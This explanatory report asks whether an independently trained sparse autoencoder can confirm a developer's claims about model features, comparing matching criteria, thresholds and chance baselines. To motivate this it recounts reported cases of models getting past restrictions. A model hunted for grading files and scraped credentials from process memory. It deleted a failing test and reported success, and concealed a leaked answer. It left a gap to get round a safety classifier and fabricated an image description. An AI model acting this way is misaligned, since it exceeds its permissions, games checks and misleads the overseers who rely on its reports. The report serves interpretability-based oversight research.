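# Can an independently trained sparse dictionary confirm a developer's claim about a model feature?

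## What does a developer claim when it reports a feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can name. AI developers use SAEs in safety testing. A developer may report that its model contains a feature for concealment, and that this feature was active while the model hid a mistake from a user. Outsiders mostly have to trust such a report, because only the developer has the SAE. But a reviewer with access to the model can train another SAE on it and look for the same feature. How much this test can confirm depends on what the developer claimed, and one sentence about a feature often contains several claims.

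### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, and passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation vector. Later layers use only the residual stream as input, so if the riskiness of a piece of code affects what the model writes next, information about that risk has to pass through it at some token.

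The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, such as academic citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and a network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are present at once. On this account, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector. SAEs depend on this working hypothesis.

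Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (1, 0) and (3, 4), the dot product is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3 and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Stretching either vector doesn't change the value. In high dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.01 in absolute value. A value of 0.13 can therefore be far above chance even though the two directions are very different.

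### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, a list with one number for each of the SAE's m latents:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E is the encoder vector of one latent, b is a list of offsets, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active, or "fires", when its number in z is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

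x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here c is a constant vector and each d is the decoder direction of one latent. The set of these directions is the dictionary, and m is its width. Widths range from a few thousand latents to many millions and are usually well above the number of dimensions in the activation.

Training adjusts E, b, c and the decoder directions over a very large number of activations so as to reduce a loss with two terms:

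loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term measures the error in the reconstruction. The other term charges for activity, at a rate λ that the researcher chooses, and it is what makes the code sparse. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two codes rebuild the activation exactly: 3 of (1, 0) plus 4 of (0, 1), or 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The charge is 7λ for the two-latent code and 5λ for the one-latent code, so training favours the single latent. (This works only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every number in z and lengthen the directions to compensate.)

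The same example shows why a latent needs an encoder vector separate from its decoder direction. The latent with decoder direction (1, 0) has to stay off when the activation is (3, 4), even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) keeps it off, since 3 − 0.75×4 = 0. Two latents can therefore match in when they switch on but differ in what they add to the reconstruction, or vice versa.

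Training rewards an SAE only for accuracy and sparsity, and nobody gives it a list of concepts. Researchers hope that a sparse description of the activations will divide them into patterns that a person recognises, and it often does. They therefore judge an SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Lowering L0 tends to lower explained variance, because accurate reconstruction is harder with fewer active latents.

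SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE uses the encoder and loss above, so its L0 depends indirectly on λ.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance and removes the need for a charge on activity.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at k.
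- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero.

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. The researcher also picks the layer, the width, the sparsity, the variant and the text that supplies the activations. None of these choices comes from the model under study, and changing any of them, even just the seed, gives a dictionary with partly different latents.

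### From latent to reported feature

A newly trained latent has only an index number. To find out what it stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent activates most strongly. They may also check which output words its decoder direction makes more likely. A person or a language model then uses this material to write a label. Researchers who start from a concept can instead write pairs of texts that differ mainly in that concept and pick out the latents that respond differently to the two.

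Once a latent has a label, a developer can monitor, steer or ablate it. Monitoring means recording when the latent fires. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of its decoder direction in the residual stream while the model runs, and observing what the model does. Ablation means removing the latent's own contribution, as if it had stayed at zero.

Developers commonly use "feature" for both the latent and what it represents, but this report distinguishes the two. A latent belongs to one SAE, and the reviewer's SAE will not contain it. A feature is supposed to be a property of the input or of the model's own state, which is the only reason anyone can hope to find it again with a different SAE.

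### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made claims of this kind in its system cards, which report its safety tests of a model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE features among the company's practical tools for investigating behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners in April 2026, uses them much more extensively.

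For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training (the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant). An automated pipeline used contrasting text pairs to pick out latents for concepts including deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend), unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers added other latents that had caught their attention in individual transcripts.

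Anthropic then sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals and recorded each latent's highest value in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those in which the latent had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character into a story. Staff read the most worrying clusters. The company sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the latents as a direct training signal.

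In one flagged transcript, the model searched a filesystem for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found them. A "strategic manipulation" latent fired during the search. In another transcript, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it used the application finder to run shell commands. Latents labeled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired.

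In the most detailed case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the environment lacked the credentials for signing. When the model reported this, the user replied that the model had managed it before. The model then inspected the process supervising it, searched the filesystem for access tokens and tried to extract tokens from that process's live memory. A latent related to security risks and data leaks fired at the first inspection and grew stronger during the memory scan. A latent for unsafe or risky code fired on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read the memory. Anthropic concluded only that there was awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, and found no clear evidence that the model knew them to be explicitly wrong.

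Anthropic kept using the method in its next releases. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the same monitoring and a new reverse search, in which a Claude-based investigator started from transcripts already flagged for bad behaviour and looked for latents that conflicted with the model's stated reasoning. In one transcript, a user had asked for a description of a missing image. The model made up a description and never acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" latent fired during that reasoning. In another, a "not legitimate" latent fired as the model dropped a correct claim because the user had pushed back. Anthropic described the pattern as knowing dishonesty, though not necessarily strategic.

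Some similar claims about a model's internal state are not based on SAE latents. For both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, Anthropic used contrastive vectors to test the effects of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A contrastive vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on matched texts that do not. For Opus 4.8, one such vector came from a single pair of sentences, one describing the Assistant as undergoing testing and the other describing it as having a conversation with a user. A reviewer can recompute that vector from the two sentences without a dictionary.

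More recent cards have moved further from SAEs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, presented its white-box findings as readouts from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one language model turns an activation into a short text and another turns the text back into an activation. Joint training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In a coding session where it could not run code, Mythos 5.1 wrote that one version of a game strategy had won in its runs. The NLA's text for those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

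A reviewer's dictionary might contain a latent that supports such a reading, but it would have no developer's latent to match. The retraining test applies most directly to claims that depend on particular latents, like those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

### Five different claims

When a developer reports that a concealment feature fired while its model covered something up, it claims that it has found a direction in the model's activations, that "concealment" is the right label for that direction, and that the direction was active at the time. Often it also suggests that the feature helped cause the behavior. A developer can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

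**A direction exists.** The narrowest claim is that the SAE learned a latent with a certain decoder direction and that this direction reflects something in the model. Anyone who has the SAE can check the first part. The second part could be false, because an SAE can learn any direction that lowers its loss, including one that results more from chance in the training run than from the model. A second dictionary is most obviously useful for testing the second part.

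**The feature means what its label suggests.** In another Mythos Preview transcript, a bug in a training task had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered the idea. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. If the latent responds to something broader, such as any mention of a failure that calls for an apology, it could fire at the same moment, and there would be much less evidence for the worry. The direction would exist whether or not the label was right, so finding the latent again does not show whether labels deserve this much trust.

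Even when a feature's label is accurate, the model's attitude can remain in dispute. When a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add the flag later. Latents for policy violation, evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of those things. Yet text readouts from a forerunner of the NLA, taken earlier, when the classifier first blocked the model, described the request as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by interpreting the latents as tracking the circumvention itself, not a belief that it was wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, but the latents alone could not establish it.

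**The feature was active, or silent, in these transcripts.** This claim depends on the transcripts and on a threshold, such as the 99th percentile in Anthropic's pipeline. Activity alone doesn't show that the model committed a misdeed, because the same latent can also fire when the model reads about one. Anthropic had to filter its clusters for this reason.

Developers also draw conclusions from inactive features, which are harder to interpret than active ones. In one Mythos Preview session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search query was too broad and returned the answer anyway. Anthropic noted that no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the query, and took this to suggest that the leak was an accident. Once the answer had appeared, latents for cheating and for holding privileged information fired strongly.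 The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing its source, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. The later activity gives some support to Anthropic's interpretation, because it shows that the SAE had latents that could detect this kind of conduct. But the concerning latents would also have been inactive if the model had an intention that the SAE had no latent for.

**Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.** Establishing this requires an intervention, because monitoring or labelling the feature is not enough. In the credentials case, Anthropic added and subtracted the decoder direction of the "unsafe and risky code" latent and measured how often the model continued searching for credentials. Subtracting the direction reduced the search, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Adding it at moderate strength also reduced the search,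 but because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding the direction at moderate strength made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the content of the risky action and a negative connotation, and that the connotation has the stronger effect at high strength. To support this, it compared the latent's decoder direction with its vectors for emotion concepts. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and high in arousal, but even the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The causal claim is therefore well supported for one transcript, but the simpler claim that more of this feature means more unsafe code is false.

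Two further results limit what we should infer from steering. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, so an effect in one snapshot may not hold in the next. When it suppressed the evaluation-awareness vectors in Opus 4.8, Anthropic also tested suppressing control vectors built from unrelated sentences, such as a pair about a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing the controls also made the model's behaviour more misaligned, though mostly by less. Some of steering's effect may therefore come from disturbing the model at all, so a causal claim needs a comparison with control vectors.

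The newest evaluation-awareness figures show how easily activity can be confused with effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score that high means that internal readouts tie the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The score comes from a judge's reading of each transcript, and cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

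**No feature of a given kind exists.** This claim would be the most reassuring for safety, but it is the hardest to support. During training, Mythos Preview once deleted a test file that its fix had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Text readouts suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader at roughly a tenth of the tokens. Anthropic found a latent for self-aware rule breaking that fired at the deletion, but none for awareness of a grader. It trusted the readouts and suspected a limitation of its SAEs, which might have been too small to learn the feature. Anthropic had full access to its own model and still did not infer absence from a failed search, and a reviewer whose search fails is in no better position to do so.

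Except for the claim of absence, each of these claims assumes that a direction tracks something in the model, but such a direction is not enough to establish any of them. A reviewer should therefore identify which claim the developer is making before training a dictionary.

### What the reviewer has to work with

The reviewer can run the same model on texts they choose and record its activations, but does not have the developer's SAE training code and so must guess many of the training details. In describing its methods for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the approximate depth of the layer and the stage of training, but did not state the SAE's width, sparsity, variant, seed or training text.

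For a fair test, "the same model" has to mean the snapshot that the developer studied, and the reviewer needs activations from the same layer of it. Anthropic ran its white-box analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview and warned that their behaviours might not be fully representative of the final version. A reviewer with only the released model would be searching a later version than the one the claim describes, so a failure to find the feature could be due to the later training.

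## What should count as the same feature in two dictionaries?

Even when a reviewer trains a dictionary on the right layer of the right snapshot, its latents come in no meaningful order, so latent 4,012 in the developer's dictionary has no connection to latent 4,012 in the reviewer's. The reviewer therefore has to decide which latent, if any, corresponds to the developer's concealment latent. Researchers have matched latents in at least six ways, by comparing the directions they add, the tokens they fire on, the explanations people give them or the effects of removing them. These criteria often disagree, so a reported match means little unless the reader knows which criterion it met.

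### The nearest direction

The simplest criterion uses decoder directions alone. The reviewer computes the cosine similarity between the developer's decoder direction d and every decoder direction dₖ in the new dictionary, and keeps the highest value:

best match for d = max over k of cos(d, dₖ)

A latent and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary count as a match if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7. Averaging this similarity over all latents gives a score for the whole dictionary, the mean maximum cosine similarity. The calculation uses only the weights of the two SAEs, so it doesn't require running the model on text. The comparison makes sense because both SAEs' directions are in the same activation space.

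Two latents with a high cosine similarity would push the residual stream in similar directions if they both fired. But cosine similarity does not test whether they fire on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can learn the right decoder direction while the matching encoder vector almost never produces one of the k largest values. Such a latent would rarely fire, so it would be useless as a monitor even if its direction matched the developer's.

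### One partner each

Several latents can have the same nearest neighbour, in which case the other dictionary has fewer counterparts than the score suggests. To rule this out, researchers pair the two dictionaries one to one and choose the pairing with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds that pairing without trying them all. Three latents per dictionary are enough to show the difference:

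| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, and B2 goes unused. The mean of the three best cosines is 0.83. In a one-to-one pairing, matching A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, a poor match, for a total of 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.95. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 raises the total to 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.75 = 2.40, the highest of the six possible pairings.

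Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of width m, with directions aᵢ and bⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/m) × max over one-to-one pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

In the example, it is 2.40/3 = 0.80. A value of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order, length and sign. For a claim about one latent, the reviewer should drop the absolute value, because a latent can only add a positive multiple of its direction, so one with the opposite direction would have roughly the opposite effect.

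PW-MCC scores whole dictionaries, so it can be high even if the one latent that matters for safety has no good counterpart. The pairing used to compute it can also mislead. If A1 is the developer's latent, the Hungarian algorithm pairs it with B2, although B1 is closer, because matching A2 with B1 gives a higher total similarity across all pairs. Some researchers accept only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each latent is the other's closest. That rule pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, and leaves A2 unmatched.

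These choices seem to matter little in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the two calculations in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the vast majority of latents had the same cosine under both.

### Encoders that agree

Paulo and Belrose also introduced a stricter test, which runs the Hungarian matching once on decoder directions and once on encoder vectors. A latent counted as "shared" only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. They called the rest orphans. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, latents for which the two matchings disagreed usually had low cosines in both, so agreement between the matchings is some evidence of a close match. The number of latents that pass depends heavily on the model and the dictionary's width.

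A latent's encoder vector only partly determines when it fires. The offset b, the threshold in a JumpReLU SAE, and competition between latents in a TopK SAE also affect this. Two latents with identical encoder vectors but different offsets could fire at very different rates.

The test can also be too strict, because a latent's encoder vector depends on which other latents are in the dictionary. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), the latent with decoder direction (1, 0) needed an encoder vector like (1, −0.75) to stay off when the latent for (0.6, 0.8) was on. In a dictionary without that other latent, the encoder vector could be (1, 0). The cosine between these two encoder vectors is 0.8, even though both latents add the same direction.

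### Firing on the same tokens

A more direct approach is to run both dictionaries on the same text and compare what their latents do. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

ρ = mean(hⱼhₖ) / √(mean(hⱼ²) × mean(hₖ²))

Here hⱼ and hₖ are the activations of the two latents on the same token, and the means are over all tokens. The value is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if one is a fixed multiple of the other on every token. To compute it, the reviewer needs the developer's activations on an agreed text, but not the developer's SAE.

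Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, suppose both dictionaries have one secrecy latent for code and another for prose, all with the same decoder direction. The developer's code latent and the reviewer's prose latent then have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. The reverse can happen when two properties always occur together with equal strength and both dictionaries give them separate, perpendicular directions. The developer's latent for one property and the reviewer's latent for the other then have a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

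The two measures disagree less sharply in trained SAEs, but they still disagree. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) studied Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models. Noël paired latents that were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine above 0.70, and checked whether both latents in a pair had their highest activation at the same token. In two comparisons, 42.7% and 38.8% of pairs did, although the median cosines were 0.90 and 0.87. Agreement rose with cosine, from about 11% for pairs between 0.50 and 0.60 to 60% and 52% for pairs above 0.90.

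Requiring two latents to share the same top token is a strict test. A typical latent in these dictionaries was active at about a hundred positions in the evaluation text, so even if two latents both fire on the same two tokens, a small difference in strength can give them different maximums. Noël's result therefore doesn't show that 60% of the matches are false. But overlap was also limited when the comparison used each latent's six strongest positions, equivalent to sharing three or four of the six. A reviewer who compares only the top few examples of two latents could easily reject a good match.

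Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured both kinds of agreement across seeds. They paired latents by decoder direction, then calculated the average decoder cosine and the average correlation between the codes of paired latents. (They call the code measure MCC, but it differs from Song and colleagues' MCC.) Their own method, which finds the best code for each activation by optimisation instead of using an encoder, scored 0.84 on directions and 0.78 on codes. Their reported gains over six existing types of SAE imply that those six averaged about 0.71 on directions and 0.57 on codes. One type, MP-SAE, came close to the new method on directions but had much lower agreement on codes. When Choi and colleagues paired latents by activation footprint (where they fire), the ranking of methods stayed the same. The choice of criterion therefore changed the scores considerably but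 had little effect on which training method looked most consistent.

Their experiments on synthetic data suggest one reason for the gap. With 3,072 true directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.983, but its codes correlated with the true ones at only 0.833. Keeping the same directions and optimising the codes for each sample raised the correlation to 0.975. So two SAEs can contain the same direction but detect it on different inputs, because a single pass through an encoder estimates the code imperfectly.

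Requiring two latents to fire on the same tokens can also be too strict. If one latent fires on the verb in "she hid the file" and another fires on the noun, they may track the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) collects the model's hidden states at the tokens where each latent fires most strongly, then measures how far one collection would have to move to become the other. Two latents can then be close without firing on any of the same tokens. Cao and colleagues designed the method to match latents across layers, so its reliability across seeds is less clear.

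### Similar explanations

System cards describe latents by their labels, so a reviewer may want to compare labels directly. Song and colleagues tested how closely explanations follow directions. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, had a language model write an explanation for each latent, and asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10:

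| Cosine of matched pair | Mean similarity of explanations | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 83% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

The relationship is strong, and it gives some support to using cosine as an easily computed proxy for meaning. But each mean comes from only 20 sampled pairs. The top band also runs from 0.58 to 1 and contains 83% of all pairs, so the table can't show whether a pair at 0.65 is nearly as good as one at 0.95.

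In one pair that Paulo and Belrose describe, with a cosine similarity of 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs after numbers. In another, with a similarity of 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviated place names and institutions in legal citations, while the explanation of its partner was just "Punctuation marks". They chose the low-cosine examples to have a good explanation on one side and a poor one on the other, so these pairs are not typical, but they show that a latent with a clear meaning in one dictionary can lack a counterpart in another.

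Explanations are weak evidence when the other criteria are missing. A dictionary may have a dozen latents that a language model would label "deception", each firing on different text, and all of them would match the developer's label. The explanation may also be wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the hypothetical example of a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may contain neither, so it would not show that an explanation mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. Many safety-relevant latents probably fire rarely too. Even good average explanation scores are weak evidence about the model, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for SAEs trained on models with random weights.

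### The same effect when removed

The most demanding criterion compares what happens when each latent is ablated. Let F be the part of the model after the SAE's layer, and a the activation at that layer. Removing latent j changes the output by

eⱼ = F(a − hⱼdⱼ) − F(a)

Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the cosine between the changes eⱼ and eₖ, pooled over all inputs. If F is approximately linear, with a matrix J that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output, this simplifies to

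causal similarity ≈ ρ × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity, because a cosine is never above 1. Latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have similar effects input by input, however close their directions are. But latents with a decoder cosine of 0 can have the same effect if later layers convert their perpendicular directions into the same change.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested SAEs trained on vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li ablated a latent in one SAE, separately ablated its Hungarian match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change. Across three combinations of model, layer and width, between 12% and 70% of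 matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the other SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Li also kept every decoder direction in an SAE but reassigned the SAE's encoders among its latents, so that each pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1. None of those pairs passed either.

Li also worked out how similar the contributions of two latents are at the SAE's own layer, before any later layer acts on them. The squared difference, relative to the squared size of the original contribution, is

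error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the ratio of the second latent's overall activation strength to the first's. If two latents are equally strong and have c = ρ = 0.9, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, above Li's limit of 0.25. The smallest possible error for any r is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens.

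This layer error predicted the result of the full ablation test with mistakes on at most 1.3% of matched pairs in any setting. Li's best rule based on directions alone, which required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, was wrong on up to 3.4%. The pass rates may not carry over to language models, particularly because some of Li's SAEs had more than 500 latents active at once. But the formula for the layer error is purely geometric, so it applies to any SAE.

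The effect of ablating a latent depends on the token where one measures it. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent activates most strongly, but Noël's Gemma Scope comparison showed that this token often differs between two dictionaries. To see how much this matters, Noël trained six SAEs, varying one training choice at a time. All six started from the same weights, so that a given index referred to the same latent in each. Noël then ablated the latents and recorded how much the model's next-token predictions changed.

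When Noël measured each SAE at its own top tokens, disagreement between the SAEs about particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% in Gemma 3 1B. Measuring all six SAEs at the same tokens reduced these figures to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the common tokens left the Gemma 2 figure at zero but gave 6.3% for Gemma 3, so part of the improvement in Gemma 3 came from the choice of rule. The comparison covers only latents that fired in all six SAEs at a common token, and the SAEs had the same starting weights, which makes them more alike than a developer's and a reviewer's would be. The result supports using the same tokens for both dictionaries, but it doesn't show that independently trained latents would agree this well.

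### Where to put the threshold

The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is a convention. Two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 0.7² = 49% of the other's squared length. Paulo and Belrose had some justification for using the 0.7 threshold, because the cosines of matched pairs in their dictionaries formed a high group and a low group, and a threshold between the two sorts most latents correctly.

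Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose their threshold differently, by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, which was now counted twice. For SAEs trained on GPT-2, latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so Leask and colleagues set the threshold there. For Gemma Scope, they chose 0.4 after an exploratory analysis.

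A pair of Gemma Scope latents with a cosine of 0.55 would therefore count as a match under Leask and colleagues' threshold but not under Paulo and Belrose's. By Noël's figures, such a pair has the same top token only about one time in nine. Leask and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 can still be right for their purpose, because they were asking whether a latent was redundant for reconstruction, and a latent can be redundant without meaning the same thing as its neighbour. Li uses a threshold of 0.96 to decide whether one latent can stand in for another in an ablation. Any statistic based on matches depends on the choice of threshold. One example is the reappearance probability that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate for each latent in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which is the chance that a similar latent turns up in a newly trained SAE. A reviewer should therefore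 report the cosine as well as whether the pair matched.

### What chance alone would give

A cosine also has to be compared with what unrelated dictionaries would produce. Take one fixed direction and one random direction in d dimensions. Their cosine is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, and the chance that it exceeds some value t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). Among F random directions, about F × e^(−dt²/2) will exceed t. The best of them lies near the value of t at which this number drops to 1:

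t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For a dictionary of F = 131,072 latents and activations with d = 4,096 dimensions, ln F is 11.8 and the chance level t is √(23.6/4,096), or about 0.076. This approximation runs slightly high, and the true average is about 0.07. A dictionary ten times as wide would raise t only to 0.083. The number of dimensions matters more. With 768 dimensions, t is about 0.16 even with only 16,384 latents.

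Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), used a more exact version of this calculation to express scores as multiples of chance. In a small model with 128 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine between TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.73, only 2.44 times chance. With 131,072 latents and 4,096 dimensions, the same score would be about ten times chance. Liu also found that the SAEs reached good reconstruction within about 20 passes over the training data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than a thousand. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) describes cases in which reconstruction looked finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. A reviewer who stops training when reconstruction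 looks good could therefore miss features that more training would have recovered.

This standard, which assumes that all directions are equally likely, puts a cosine of 0.7 in a large model far above chance. But in real models, activations vary much more along some directions than others, and SAE latents concentrate along those directions. If the latents of both dictionaries lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best match among 131,072 random directions in that space would have a cosine above 0.4, enough to pass the threshold that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma Scope. Two SAEs could then match because they both reflect the overall shape of the activations, even if they haven't found the same feature.

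The reviewer therefore needs an empirical null baseline from running the same comparison on data that share the general shape of the activations but not their content. In one such control, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. A latent in the reviewer's dictionary should match the developer's clearly better than the latents of such a control SAE do.

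Training procedures, as well as chance, can produce spurious matches. Some recipes restart latents that never fire, and Liu found that this briefly raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 before the similarity fell below the level without restarts. Using the same seed can also produce spurious matches. In an SAE described in *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the trained decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.895 with their random starting points, so another SAE started from the same weights would look similar whatever it learned. The similarity to the starting points varies greatly between SAEs, and in one of Noël's the median cosine was only 0.231.

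The problem may affect Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose report that its developers told them the whole collection used one seed, whereas Noël describes public collections as varying the seed. If Paulo and Belrose are right, some latents in Noël's comparison might have similar directions because they started in the same place, which could partly explain why they peak at different tokens. Either way, a reviewer should avoid the default seed of a common software library, since the developer may have used it.

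### Searching for a label

The reviewer can compare directions, tokens or effects only if the developer discloses the latent's vectors or activations. If the developer publishes only a label, such as "concealment", the reviewer has to search the whole dictionary for a latent that fits, and a large dictionary usually contains one.

Suppose the reviewer writes ten pairs of texts, each with one text that involves concealment and one that does not, and looks for latents that are more active on the concealment text in every pair. A latent unrelated to concealment that is more active on either text at random would pass with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If all 131,072 latents behaved this way, an average of 128 would pass. With 27 pairs, the expected number of false hits would fall to about 0.001.

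Unlike coin flips, most real latents would be inactive on all the texts, which reduces the number of false hits. But others might respond to something the concealment texts happen to share, such as a nervous tone or the word "file", and adding more pairs of the same kind would only make these latents look better. The developer runs the same risk, because Anthropic's pipeline also used contrasting text pairs to pick out latents. If the reviewer reuses the developer's pairs, both of them can find a latent for nervous tone and label it concealment.

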